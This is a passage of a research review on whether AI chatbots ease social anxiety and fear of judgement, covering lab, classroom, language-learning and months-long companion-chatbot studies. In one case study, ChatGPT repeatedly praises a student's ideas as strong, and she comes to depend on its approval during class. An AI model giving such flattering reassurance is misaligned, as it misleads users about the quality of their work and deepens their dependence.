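Raveendhran and Foulk conclude that AI support improves well-being because it lowers fear of negative evaluation. They support this explanation with a mediation analysis. In Study 1, they estimated that reduced fear lowered anxiety by 0.10 to 0.23 points. The total difference in anxiety was 0.54 points, so the measured reduction in fear explains only about a fifth to two-fifths of it.

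Even that part is uncertain, because Raveendhran and Foulk randomly assigned the label but only measured the fear. The label may have calmed people for another reason, such as amusement at complaining to a computer about their boss, and calmer people may be less inclined to think that others are judging them. Anxiety would then fall before fear, but the analysis would produce much the same numbers. Participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting after the message, so the order of the changes is unknown. The questionnaires also overlap, because the negative mood scale includes "anxious" and "intimidated", which someone worried about being judged would be likely to tick.

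In Study 3 the analysis again found a benefit through reduced fear, although the two groups ended up equally anxious. Both results can be true because the overall effect also includes effects that don't involve fear. If the benefit was real, something else about the chatbot must have made people feel worse by a similar amount, so the student would notice little or no overall effect.

A better test would vary only whether participants expect to be judged. Everyone would talk to the same chatbot, but researchers would tell a randomly chosen half beforehand that a person would read the conversation. If the chatbot helps mainly by reducing fear of judgement, that half should lose most of the benefit.

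The results may also be out of date. Raveendhran and Foulk published in September 2026, but they collected the data for Studies 1 and 2 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when few participants could have had a fluent conversation with a machine. They collected the data for Studies 4 to 6 in autumn 2024. They expect the gap to narrow as people get used to AI support.

The upsets were minor, and participants rated their feelings immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether the calm lasted. Raveendhran and Foulk also did not select people for social anxiety or test whether the effect varied between people. A Swedish trial used a similar method with people in treatment, misinforming them about who wrote their feedback.

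### Virtual interviewers

An older line of research came close to varying how much judgement people expected. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California published an experiment in which a virtual human, a computer-generated character, interviewed people about their health. They recruited 239 adults for a session that imitated a clinic intake appointment, according to Hatmaker's *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor*. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that people who believed they were speaking only to a computer disclosed more and said they were less afraid of disclosing. USC Today adds that this held no matter how embarrassing the symptoms were.

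In a related paper, *It's Only a Computer*, the same four researchers (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues) had a person operate the character in some interviews and software in others. They independently varied whether participants believed a person or software was in control. People who thought the interviewer was automated were less reluctant to disclose and tried less hard to make a good impression, whether or not it really was. The actual operator affected only how usable people found the system.

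In these experiments, the character on the screen stayed the same and only the supposed listener changed, which makes it more plausible that expected judgement plays a role. But the researchers studied disclosure, and telling a machine more doesn't show that someone will be less afraid of the next human interviewer. The extra disclosure may also depend on the topic. Raveendhran and Foulk's participants used no more emotional language with an AI than with a human, perhaps because they had little to hide when complaining about a rude driver.

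### Brainstorming with a bot

The student in the seminar fears offering an idea, and brainstorming experiments come closer to that situation. Psychologists who study groups use the term "evaluation apprehension" for the worry that others will think badly of one's contribution. It is much like fear of negative evaluation, but tied to a particular task.

In *IdeaBot*, Hwang and Won (2021) asked people recruited online to spend ten minutes in a text chat with a partner, thinking of ways to save water and energy. The partner was either a simple scripted chatbot or a research assistant working from a similar script, and both drew on the same ten ideas. Over three studies, Hwang and Won varied what the partner was and what participants believed it to be.

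| | Who was really typing | Ideas with a supposed bot | Ideas with a supposed human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (63 people) | Chatbot or research assistant, as described | 6.85 | 3.62 |
| Study 2 (68 people) | Research assistant for everyone | 5.29 | 2.70 |
| Study 3 (54 people) | Chatbot for everyone | 6.04 | 3.19 |

People produced about twice as many ideas when they believed their partner was a bot, regardless of who or what was actually typing. Worryingly, the paper reports identical test statistics for the number of ideas in Studies 2 and 3, which is practically impossible with different participants. But the averages and spreads differ between the two studies, and recalculating from them still gives a large effect in each.

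It is much less clear that people produced the extra ideas because they feared judgement less. In Study 1, they were as concerned about the bot's opinion as about the human's, and felt more pressure to contribute with the bot. They worried less about the supposed bot's opinion only in Study 2 (3.91 against 4.91 on a 7-point scale). Hwang and Won also write that people in Study 3 felt freer to express their thoughts with the bot, but the averages they report are in the opposite direction.

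Wieland, de Wit and de Rooij (2022) tested the explanation directly in *Electronic Brainstorming With a Chatbot Partner*. They asked 120 Dutch speakers, mostly students, for ideas about overpopulation, a topic they chose because some possible ideas are taboo. Every participant received the same automated messages, presented as coming from either a chatbot or a student assistant. One message criticised the participant's ideas to show that the partner could see and judge them.

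Participants offered an average of 12.9 ideas to the partner labelled a chatbot and 8.7 to the one labelled a student, a large effect (d of about 0.9). Their self-reported evaluation apprehension was almost identical, at 2.57 and 2.58 out of 5. A study of this size could have missed a small drop in apprehension, but probably not one as large as Raveendhran and Foulk found in their first study.

Wieland and colleagues suggest other reasons. The chatbot may have been a novelty. People may have worked harder to make up for a partner that, according to the instructions, only repeated ideas from existing data. Or they may have felt that they could say anything to a chatbot, which is not quite the same as fearing it less. However, participants rated the "chatbot" as just as humanlike as the "student", so it is uncertain how firmly they held the belief that the experiment depended on.

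Other experiments did find less fear. Wieland and colleagues report that in Gozzo and de Rooij (2021), *Creative Collaboration with the “Brain” of a Search Engine*, people who worked on word associations with a supposed AI had less evaluation apprehension than those with a supposed human partner. In Siemon (2023), *Let the computer evaluate your idea*, an experiment with 228 people, those who presented an idea to an AI system for evaluation felt no apprehension, while those who presented it to a human did.

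The results may differ because the tasks did. Siemon's experiment centred on evaluation, so participants had a definite reason to fear a human evaluator. People had less to fear from an anonymous brainstorming partner they would never meet. If so, a chatbot should bring the most relief where the human alternative is most threatening, as in an oral exam. But Raveendhran and Foulk found a difference even where hardly anyone was afraid, so this can't be the full explanation.

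### Whether anxious people gain more

Most of these experiments report averages for ordinary volunteers, who have much less fear to reduce than people with social anxiety disorder. Socially anxious people might therefore gain more from a machine partner, or they might gain less if they expect judgment so strongly that they expect it even from a machine.

IdeaBot is one of the few studies that examined whether anxiety affects how people respond to a machine partner compared with a human one. Before the task, Hwang and Won gave participants a 12-item questionnaire on anxiety about group communication, and the average score was around 4 out of 7. The items cover sensitivity to criticism and nervousness when speaking in public, but also whether people dominate conversations, so the questionnaire measures something broader than social anxiety. In Study 1, people who scored above about 5 were more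 confident in their own creativity after working with the bot than after working with the human. Hwang and Won found no such pattern in Study 2, where a person typed all the messages. In Study 3, where everyone worked with a chatbot, the pattern reappeared but was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

Hwang and Won think that anxious people benefit when the partner also sounds like a machine, because a human tone reminds them of human judgement. If so, both the label and the partner's behaviour matter for anxious people, and designers who make chatbots sound warmer could be removing part of what helps. Very little data supports this idea. The average and spread of the scores suggest that only about eleven of the 63 people in Study 1 were above the threshold, and those eleven were divided between the bot and the human. In Study 3 the number was probably about seven. In groups this small,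 a pattern can appear or disappear by chance. The gain was also in confidence about a task just completed with a bot, and Hwang and Won did not observe anyone in a later meeting with people.

Research on virtual interviewers gives a second hint. Kang and Gratch, in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, compared interviews with virtual humans and interviews with videos of real people, and examined whether a character's responsive gestures changed how social anxiety affects what people reveal. According to the title, the virtual humans got socially anxious people to talk about themselves, so the gain was again in talking to the machine.

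### A silent companion

In all these experiments the partner receives or answers what people say. Researchers at the University of Würzburg removed the conversation to see whether mere company reduces fear. Biologists call this effect social buffering and have observed it in animals from rats to zebrafish. In *Social buffering of human fear is shaped by gender, social concern*, Qi, Bruch and colleagues (2021) played unpleasant and neutral sounds to healthy volunteers through headphones. Some sat alone, and others shared the room with a silent stranger of the same sex who faced the wall. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat and is not under conscious control.

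In the first study, with 134 people, having a stranger in the room reduced women's response to the unpleasant sounds by almost half but made no difference to men's. It helped women less if they scored high on social concern, the fear that other people will notice them trembling, blushing or sweating. These women may have seen the stranger partly as a threat.

Qi and colleagues then repeated the experiment in virtual reality with 51 women. The companion was a digital copy of the same stranger, and participants knew that no human was controlling it. Women with the virtual companion again had a skin response about half as large as that of women alone in the virtual room (0.046 against 0.086), but this time social concern did not significantly affect the benefit. The comparison between real and virtual company is limited because the volunteers came from two separate studies. Still, it fits the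 idea that a machine can give company without the threat of judgement.

Grit Hein, the neuroscientist who led the research, said in a summary published by News-Medical (2022) that virtual company reduces anxiety "especially in socially anxious women". The paper doesn't support "especially", because women with high and low social concern benefited about equally. The women also weren't socially anxious in a clinical sense, since Qi and colleagues accepted only people with no history of psychiatric disorder.

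This experiment comes closest to testing buffering in Cohen and Wills's sense, because Qi and colleagues used two levels of stress (unpleasant and neutral sounds) and tested people with and without company. Their main analysis of company used only the unpleasant sounds, so it did not formally test whether company helped more under stress. But the women who were alone barely reacted to the neutral sounds, which left little for a companion to reduce, so buffering is the more likely interpretation.

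However, the companion seems to have buffered fear of a noise. Nobody watched or evaluated the participants, and being calmer during a scream may not make someone calmer in a seminar. The relief was also purely physical. The women rated the sounds as just as unpleasant with company as without, whereas Raveendhran and Foulk's participants reported feeling better, but that study took no physical measurements. Without an experiment that measures both during a social threat, it is hard to know whether the two kinds of relief are related.

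According to idw's *Virtual Companions for Real Fears* (2025), the Würzburg group ran a follow-up, again with female participants, to test what sort of figure works. They compared a virtual woman, a virtual man, a plain wooden mannequin, a cloud of dots in roughly human shape and an empty room. The woman and the mannequin both calmed participants. The cloud had no effect, which is evidence against distraction alone as the explanation, and the man made the response worse.

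The mannequin calmed participants only if the researchers had said it could receive an alert if the participant felt unwell. As in the experiments with labels, the effect depended on what people believed about the figure, but here they had to believe it could help them. If people relaxed with machines only because they expected nothing from them, the mannequin should have been calming without any role. Hein calls such a figure a "safety cue". Exposure therapists would recognise the description and want to know how the women reacted to the next scream once the mannequin had gone.

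## Classroom studies of practice with AI and speaking up

Feeling calmer with AI is of little use to a student who still falls silent in seminars. Researchers can only tell whether practice with AI carries over by observing people among other people, and few have done so. The best evidence comes from a business school where teaching assistants counted every comment.

### Arguing with a machine before class

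*How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 759 MBA students at Columbia Business School. They all took the same strategy course in autumn 2025, in ten sections of 72 to 77 students that met to discuss business cases. The researchers randomly chose two of ten class meetings for each student. The student could prepare for only those two meetings with CAiSEY, a voice-based AI discussion partner that the team had developed for the course.

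Each conversation started from a question about the case, such as whether a publicly owned firm is obliged to consider sustainability. The student chose a side and CAiSEY took the other. They argued aloud, turn by turn, until the student decided to stop, typically after about ten minutes. The student then wrote a short reflection and received automatic feedback.

Teaching assistants who did not know which students had practised noted each time a student spoke in class. They also noted "cold calls", in which the instructor picks someone whose hand is not up, and Wang and colleagues subtracted these to leave only voluntary comments. The main analysis covers 504 students, excluding two sections that had not recorded cold calls separately and students who had missed one of their assigned meetings. Students made an average of 0.73 voluntary comments per meeting, and in nearly half of all cases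 a student made none.

The table shows the estimated change in voluntary comments per meeting for students who talked to CAiSEY for at least ten minutes.

| Meetings counted | First practice | Second practice |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting they practised for | −0.040 | −0.036 |
| The next meeting | −0.151 | +0.183 |
| All later meetings | −0.059 | +0.227 |

Only three estimates (−0.151, +0.183 and +0.227) are statistically distinguishable from zero. Practice made no detectable difference to how much students spoke in the discussion they had practised for. In the meeting after their first practice, they spoke less than expected, by about a fifth of the average. After their second practice, they spoke more, both in the next meeting and over the rest of the course.

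### How large the gain is

Dividing 0.227 by the average of 0.73 gives 31%, the figure that Wang and colleagues put in their summary. It amounts to one extra comment every four or five meetings. However, it describes the second practice only. Leaving out a correction for how often each student spoke last time, their model is:

comments = student's usual level + level of that meeting + *β*₁(first practice done) + *β*₂(second practice done)

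The 0.227 is *β*₂, the difference between students who have practised twice and those who have practised once. Comparing two practices with none requires adding *β*₁, which gives −0.059 + 0.227 = 0.168, or 23% of the average. The margin of error on that sum runs from about −0.11 to 0.44, so the result is consistent with no effect. This sum is more relevant than the 31% to a student deciding whether to start using such a tool.

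The 0.227 figure also applies only to students who kept talking for ten minutes. More than nine in ten students used CAiSEY when their turn came, but only about half talked for that long. Comparing the long talkers with everyone else would have been misleading, because keen students probably talk longer to a chatbot and also speak more in class. The researchers therefore first estimated the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to use CAiSEY, whatever the student then did. A second assignment raised later comments by 0.112 per meeting, or 15%.

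Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of a conversation by scaling up the effect of a second assignment, which raised the share of students who had a ten-minute conversation by 53 percentage points. If those conversations account for the whole effect, each is worth roughly 0.112 ÷ 0.53, or 0.21, and the full model's estimate is 0.227. But this assumes that shorter conversations have no effect. When they counted every conversation of four minutes or more, which included nearly all of them, the estimate fell to 0.122, or 17%, which is probably a fairer figure for a typical conversation.

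The total gain is modest. For a student with assignments in the third and fifth meetings, the second assignment led to an estimated 0.65 extra comments over the eight meetings from the fifth to the last. The evidence for this gain is also not very strong, because all three significant results in the table pass the usual threshold only narrowly, and Wang and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran. The drop after the first practice may be due to chance, or losing an argument to the AI may have made some students more cautious for a week.

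### Better prepared or less afraid

Students who had argued about a case for ten minutes made no extra comments when the class discussed that case. They spoke more in later meetings, about other cases, although their feelings about their classmates hadn't changed. Better knowledge of the case they had argued about doesn't seem to explain the increase, since it would have been most useful in the discussion of that case.

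Defending a position twice may have made students better at analysing cases in general, and this broader version of the explanation is harder to rule out. Students did report learning more after practising in the second half of the course, though they were no more focused or motivated. Wang and colleagues expected CAiSEY to work both by improving students' grasp of the material and by making them less anxious. Their experiment can't separate the two, and it didn't measure fear of negative evaluation.

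At the midterm and at the end of the course, Wang and colleagues asked students how comfortable they felt speaking up. The average rose from 5.56 to 5.67 on a 7-point scale. The researchers estimate that each ten-minute conversation in the second half of the course added 0.13 points, about a tenth of the spread between students. This estimate assumes that comfort would have stayed the same without CAiSEY, which is doubtful because people often relax as they get to know a class.

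The random timing allows a stricter test. If practice makes students more comfortable, those who practised late should have gained more comfort between the two surveys than those who practised early. Adding the two published coefficients for assignment (0.076 and −0.021) gives a difference of 0.055 points for each practice that came late rather than early, with a roughly calculated margin of error of about 0.13 points either way. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a second practice got students to speak more, but only weak evidence that they felt more comfortable doing it.

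The students were not anxious. Before the course, they rated their comfort with participating at an average of 5.6 to 5.8 out of 7, depending on when their assignments fell. Wang and colleagues used these ratings only to check that early and late users were alike at the start. They reported no separate results for the least comfortable students, so the extra comments could all have come from people who already liked to talk.

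Two comparisons are also missing. Every student got two practices, for fairness, so everyone had had the chance to use CAiSEY by the end of the course, leaving no comparison group without it. Nobody practised with a human partner either, because the team thought this would be too hard to standardise and monitor. A classmate might have done just as well. Wang and colleagues cite promising evidence from Mundelsee and Jurkowski (2021) for rehearsing with a classmate before class. They also describe an experiment by Tyrrell and colleagues (2025) in which almost 400 British medical students rated their own communication skills as improving nearly as much with an AI patient as with a human one.

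Despite these gaps, the Columbia experiment goes further than earlier work because it measured behaviour. The closest earlier study Wang and colleagues found was a 2023 trial by Ghosh and colleagues, in which some students used a self-guided digital tool without generative AI for one session. Those students reported less fear of negative evaluation, but nobody recorded whether they spoke.

### Practising a foreign language

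Most research on speaking practice with AI comes from language teaching. Learners who have to speak a foreign language in class often fear that others will judge their mistakes, which is close to the central fear in social anxiety. But questionnaires on language anxiety also cover worry about exams, and a learner may be nervous only because she doesn't know the words. Researchers often pair these questionnaires with one on "willingness to communicate", or how ready a person is to start speaking given the chance. None of the studies below selected participants for social anxiety.

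This research began before LLM chatbots were common. In *The impact of Google Assistant on adolescent EFL learners’ willingness to communicate*, Tai and Chen (2023) had 112 eighth-graders in Taiwan practise English with a voice assistant for two weeks. The pupils became more confident, more willing to speak and less anxious. Tai's *Comparing the effects of intelligent personal assistant-human and human-human interactions* (2024) compared 92 learners in three groups, one that practised with a voice assistant and two that had only human tutors. The voice assistant group became more willing to speak English and less anxious than the others. Wang and colleagues point out that Tai did not assign students at random and relied on students' own reports of their willingness.

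A human appearance has not obviously been a drawback in newer chatbots. *The impact of different conversational generative AI chatbots on EFL learners* (2024) compared three groups of 33 Chinese undergraduates. One group spoke with the teacher and classmates, another used a chatbot with text and voice, and the third used a chatbot with a human-like avatar. The avatar group became significantly more willing to speak and felt more competent. This seems at odds with Hwang and Won's suggestion that human features remind anxious people of human judgement, although these learners were not selected for anxiety.

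More recent studies have been less encouraging about anxiety. Miao and Hu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted speaking in Spanish as a foreign language*, followed 69 Chinese university students through a 16-week beginners' course. One class of 35 spent part of each lesson talking to the app TalkPal AI, about 160 minutes in total, while a class of 34 did ordinary speaking exercises. Only the change in boredom differed significantly between the classes, with boredom falling in the AI class. Anxiety fell slightly in the AI class, from 2.87 to 2.72 out of 5, and barely changed in the other (2.87 to 2.90). With so few students, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, but the study could also have missed a real effect.

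The interviews suggest that anxiety changed so little because students felt relief during practice, but the situation they feared most stayed just as frightening. Students told Miao and Hu that they were less nervous with the app than in front of classmates because they didn't have to worry about puzzled looks. But one who enjoyed the practice still worried whenever the oral exam came to mind.

Willingness to speak was higher in the AI class at the end of the course (3.68 against 3.32), but that class had also started higher, and the difference in improvement was not significant. A more basic problem is that the two classes answered questions about different activities. Miao and Hu told the AI class to answer the questions about enjoyment with the app in mind, and across the questionnaires the AI class was rating conversations with the app while the other class was rating exercises with people.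 Some of the higher willingness may therefore be willingness to talk to a machine.

Wang and Li (2026), in *AI-Assisted Speaking Practice and Human-Directed Communicative Readiness*, criticise earlier research for blurring this distinction. They asked 708 English learners specifically about speaking with teachers, fellow students and less familiar people. Those who had practised more with AI over the past four weeks were more willing to speak with people (a standardised association of 0.38) and less anxious about it (−0.42). This was a single survey, so the associations may arise because confident speakers practise more, with AI and with everyone else.

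In a second study, Wang and Li asked 726 students to imagine a five-minute English discussion with two other students, after ten minutes' preparation. Some imagined preparing with an AI voice assistant that asked questions and gave feedback, and others with a phone that only recorded them. Students who imagined the AI expected to be more willing to speak. The difference was large if the discussion would count towards their grade (d = 1.35) and much smaller if it would not (d = 0.34). However, the AI's effect on how early students would want to speak was smaller in the graded discussion than in the ungraded one.

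The whole questionnaire took about a minute and a half, and nobody practised or spoke. The results show that students expect preparing with AI to help in the very next discussion, but Wang and Li say the results don't show transfer. At Columbia, where students actually prepared and then had the discussion, the preparation made no difference until later.

Exams are a harder test of whether chatbots reduce fear, because their purpose is to judge. In *Reducing anxiety and enhancing performance* (Susoy, 2026), 48 first-year students at a Turkish university took two English speaking exams two weeks apart, one run by a chatbot and one by human examiners. Half took the chatbot exam first. On a scale from 33 to 165, their anxiety averaged 98.5 before the chatbot exam and 102.9 before the human one. Susoy reports an effect size of 0.39, which is the average difference divided by how much that difference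 varied between students. Dividing by the spread of the anxiety scores, as other studies in this field do, gives about 0.17, which is very small. Students who were more anxious before one exam were also more anxious before the other (correlation 0.92), and their marks were no better with the chatbot.

Anxious students scored lower with human examiners, but in the chatbot exam anxiety and marks were almost unrelated. Perhaps anxiety lowers marks less when a chatbot asks the questions. If so, a chatbot exam would be easier on anxious students, but it wouldn't prepare them for a human examiner.

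Speaking can also improve for reasons unrelated to fear. Mousazadeh (2026), in *Generative AI and Oral Proficiency*, compared 190 Iranian learners who practised with ChatGPT with 190 who did the same tasks in pairs. Both groups practised for half an hour three times a week over eight weeks. Raters who did not know which group each learner was in scored recorded interviews out of 20. The detailed results show a gain of 2.35 points for the ChatGPT group and 0.50 for the pairs, but the summary gives 2.90 and 0.75, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Changes in anxiety did not significantly explain the difference. ChatGPT's immediate corrections, which a partner at the same level often can't give, may account for much of it.

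Learners tend to give a different explanation. Those in *AI as a reflective partner in EFL speaking* (2026) said they spoke more because they felt calmer and more in control, and did not credit better accuracy or fluency. Anxiety did not explain why Mousazadeh's learners became more proficient, but both findings can be true, since marks in an interview and readiness to speak are different outcomes. People are not always good at identifying why their own behaviour changed, so these learners' interviews can't establish what happened at Columbia.

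*A study on the correlation between the perception of intelligent college English* (2026) found that in AI-supported courses, students with more anxiety were still less willing to communicate. Confidence in their own ability seemed to matter somewhat more for the anxious students, but this result was only marginally significant.

### Rehearsing and asking for approval

The Columbia students were mostly at ease in class before they started, but an instructor at a public university in the United States worked with students who were not. In autumn 2024, six of the 25 people in an introductory educational psychology course told the instructor they expected trouble with class participation, a core requirement. Four gave anxiety as the reason and agreed to try a chatbot. None had a diagnosis on file. The instructor gave them sample prompts, met them regularly, and explained that the aim was to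 eventually speak without the chatbot.

One of them, a psychology student, typed her ideas into ChatGPT during the discussion, but the class moved on before she could read the reply. ChatGPT also praised her ideas and added details, which made her feel that she had to say all of it, and she ended up saying nothing. By the middle of the semester she rarely used it in class because she could largely predict its replies.

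Another student, who described themself as neurodivergent, soon chose to use the chatbot only before class. They asked it how classmates might react and what objections they might raise. For instance, before a debate on screen time, the student tested the argument that watching together can bring families and friends closer, then revised it to answer the objections. By the end of the semester, they spoke more often than anyone else in the class.

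A music student mainly wanted to know whether her ideas were good. ChatGPT repeatedly told her they were strong, but in class her comments seemed to make little impression, and they sounded better to her when the instructor rephrased them. She kept checking her thoughts with ChatGPT during discussions, sometimes frantically, and increasingly doubted her own instincts.

The fourth student had moved from the Caribbean as a teenager. She wanted to tell the class that her family used Vicks VapoRub for everything from headaches to open wounds, but she wasn't sure Americans would understand. A chatbot reassured her and helped her connect the story to the course's material on parents' cultural beliefs. The class loved the story. She still consulted Google Gemini during class for the rest of the semester, though the instructor reminded her privately that this was not the plan.

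All four spoke more than before, but only the psychology student and the neurodivergent student eventually managed mostly without the chatbot. The other two treated its approval as a requirement for speaking. The instructor concluded that students should use chatbots to rehearse a discussion, not to check whether their ideas are good enough.

This is plausible and fits Aboujaoude's account of reassurance, but four volunteers can't establish it. The instructor taught, advised and observed them, and gave them other help, such as a discreet signal for when they wanted to be called on. The students who doubted themselves most may have asked for approval because of their doubts, and might have struggled just as much with any other method. How independent the psychology student became is also debatable. A therapist who follows Clark and Wells might ask whether she had given up a safety behaviour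 or learned to do it in her head.

The timing problem seems to have a partial solution. In *Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication*, Qin, Peng and colleagues (2026) paired 25 Chinese speakers with 25 native English speakers for two tasks over video, one with an AI translation tool and one without. When the Chinese speaker used the tool, the partner saw a message asking for patience and could reply with an emoji or a few words. With the tool, the Chinese speakers worried less about interruptions and about what their partner was thinking, and felt more confident in their speaking. An earlier AI assistant without such a message made some users more anxious, partly because of awkward pauses.

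Qin and colleagues attribute part of the relief to the partners' encouraging responses. The partners knew why the conversation had stopped, whereas the psychology student's classmates saw only someone typing. A message like this may also counter the habit of hiding difficulties, which is common in social anxiety. It would be harder to arrange in a seminar of 25 people because the discussion would continue in the meantime.

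CAiSEY contradicted every student, whichever side they took, but the social risk was low because no classmate was listening and the instructors did not know who had used it. The theory that people learn from surprise suggests why the opposition could help. The student in the seminar expects her point to collapse as soon as someone objects to it. A chatbot that objects gives her a chance to discover that she can answer, which praise would not do. Wang and colleagues did not test an agreeable version of CAiSEY, so the result may not have depended on the arguing. The neurodivergent student, however, had arrived at much the same method by asking an ordinary chatbot for objections.

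## Studies of weeks or months of chatbot use, and of stopping

The MBA students at Columbia used CAiSEY to prepare for a class, but people who chat for company usually have no such goal and may continue for months. Their social anxiety should fall if each calm conversation makes them slightly less afraid of people, and stay level or rise if the chatbot takes the place of people. Several teams have given people a chatbot for between two weeks and five months, and one team paid people to stop using AI. Nearly all of them measured loneliness, but only two, working with Korean and Chinese students, also measured social anxiety.

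### A month with Luda Lee

Luda Lee is a Korean chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old female university student. ScatterLab developed it to befriend users, not to treat them. For *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues recruited students who had never used it and screened out those with suicidal thoughts or signs of severe mental illness. They encouraged the students to chat with it at least three times a week for four weeks in autumn 2023, and kept those who chatted less often in the study. The 176 students who finished filled in the same questionnaires three times.

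| Average score | Before | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety (Liebowitz scale) | 25.30 | 24.44 | 23.20 |
| Loneliness (UCLA scale) | 27.97 | 26.78 | 26.39 |
| Negative feelings | 23.62 | 20.85 | 21.18 |
| Positive feelings | 29.93 | 28.62 | 28.86 |

Social anxiety fell by 2.1 points in four weeks, a statistically significant but tiny change (d of about 0.15). A student's score would fall by about as much if they rated two of the scale's 24 situations one step less frightening. Loneliness fell by a similar amount (d of about 0.14), mostly in the first two weeks.

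The students' starting average of 25.3 is below 30, the usual cut-off for probable disorder. Kim and colleagues compare it with earlier Korean averages of 19.2 for students and 30.6 for patients. Surprisingly, the patients' average barely reached the cut-off. The earlier researchers may have added up only the fear ratings or only the avoidance ratings, which would halve the maximum score to 72. If Kim and colleagues did the same, their students were more anxious than the usual cut-off suggests. Either way, their average was about halfway between those of ordinary students and patients.

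Everyone in the study used Luda, so the scores might have fallen without it. People who sign up in a bad week tend to score closer to their usual level a month later, an effect called regression to the mean.

The effect of regression to the mean can be roughly estimated from the published figures. The students started about 6 points above the Korean student average, and the correlation between their first and last scores works out at about 0.80. If a high score that week made people more likely to sign up, about a fifth of the 6-point gap should have closed by itself. That would be 1.2 points, more than half of the observed fall. But if the volunteers were a more anxious group all year round, regression would explain none of it.

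Other possible explanations are that the students were settling into a new term, or that they answered differently once the questionnaires were familiar. Positive feelings fell along with negative ones, which is odd if Luda was cheering people up, but makes sense if people choose lower numbers the second time they rate a list of emotions. Familiarity can't fully explain the results, though, because the students' scores for depression, general anxiety and stress hardly changed.

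Kim and colleagues also looked for signs that Luda itself was responsible. Students who said they had confided in it more were less lonely at week 4, after allowing for how lonely they were at the start. Only the starting score significantly predicted later social anxiety. Finding Luda useful made no significant difference, and the final statistical model for social anxiety did not include closeness to the chatbot or confiding in it.

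In written comments, 59 students mentioned Luda's empathy and 54 complained that it forgot what they had told it. Thirteen said it messaged them too much, and ten said it flirted. When the researchers asked who might benefit from such a chatbot, 54 named lonely people and 11 named people who had withdrawn from others. Some comments described Luda as a conversation teacher for people with few relationships, which is close to the idea of rehearsal. But the students were guessing about other people, and the researchers did not ask whether anyone had started talking to classmates more.

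### Five months with Replika

Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo followed users for longer and had a comparison group. According to Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, they randomly divided 120 severely lonely Chinese college students into two groups. One group used Replika according to a detailed plan, regularly telling it how they felt, having deep conversations with it, completing its psychological assessments and getting help with their studies. The other group had the usual campus support, including counselling rooms, online counselling and mental health events, and the researchers encouraged these students' teachers to pay attention to them.

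After one, three and five months, people in the Replika group were less lonely and less socially anxious than those in the other group. They were also more resilient and more confident in their social abilities.

Regression to the mean would have lowered scores in both groups, so this is the most encouraging result for the idea that chatbots reduce social anxiety. It is also hard to interpret. Hedrih gives no scores, so the advantage could be as small as Luda's or much larger, and it isn't clear how socially anxious the students were at the start. Lu and Guo selected them for loneliness, and a student can be very lonely without being socially anxious, for instance after moving to a new city.

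The groups also differed in how much they were asked to do. Students with Replika had tasks every week, while the others were offered counselling that they could go the whole five months without using. This comparison suits a college deciding whether such a plan works better than its usual services. Testing whether talking to a chatbot reduces fear would require a second group with an equally busy plan, such as writing about the same feelings in a diary. The students probably also knew which group was supposed to improve, as Hedrih points out, and may have answered accordingly. More confidence on a questionnaire is a good sign, but the account includes no observation of the students among other people.

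### Compared with word games and a fellow student

Two randomised studies also gave the comparison group an activity, and in both the chatbot's apparent benefit disappeared. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Both activities involve typing alone into an app that rewards regular use. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof and completed their activity on an average of 6.6 days a week. Guingrich interviewed every participant at the start and end, so both groups received the same attention from a researcher.

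Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", a scale of how satisfied people are with their relationships and whether they feel they belong. The study did not measure social anxiety. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it had a good chance of detecting a d of about 0.45 but would usually miss one of 0.15. The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit or harm, but the study could easily have missed an effect the size of Luda's.

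The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. After a week, the Replika users averaged 1.95 on a 5-point scale and the players 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the questionnaire has items such as "I want or need company right now", which do not mention people and could equally express a lack of company. The distinction matters for someone who wants company but dreads rejection. If a chatbot increased her desire for company without reducing her dread, she might accept an invitation, or she might just feel worse.

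People who thought of Replika as more humanlike, with feelings or consciousness, were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with friends and family (correlations of 0.61 to 0.71), but their scores on the social health scale did not differ significantly. Users' own reports that a chatbot has improved their social life are therefore limited evidence that it has. The pattern also fits poorly with mind perception theory, which implies that people are most comfortable with a machine they think feels nothing. It does not refute the theory, because being comfortable with a chatbot is different from thinking it helps one's family relationships, and people who wanted company more at the start were also more inclined to see Replika as humanlike.

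Four weeks after the study, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. Guingrich and Graziano also found that the 31 Replika users who were more vulnerable, judging by their loneliness, self-esteem and mental health, reported no more impact on their social lives than the other 47. Both results are reassuring about people assigned a chatbot by a researcher, but they are weaker evidence about people who seek one out.

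Interest in a chatbot may fade even during a study. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier experiment by Croes and Antheunis (2021) in which 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. They liked it less and told it less as time went on. The experiment predates the widespread use of LLM chatbots, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the relief people feel in a single laboratory session will continue with regular use.

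*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, who randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and some wrote one sentence about their day. Students who texted a person became less lonely and ended up less lonely than the diary writers. Those who texted Sam ended up no less lonely than the diary writers.

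The researchers analysed the messages and found that Sam offered more empathy and engagement than the human partners did. Students also felt less negative straight after texting Sam, as they did after texting a person. However, this relief each evening did not lead to less loneliness over the two weeks.

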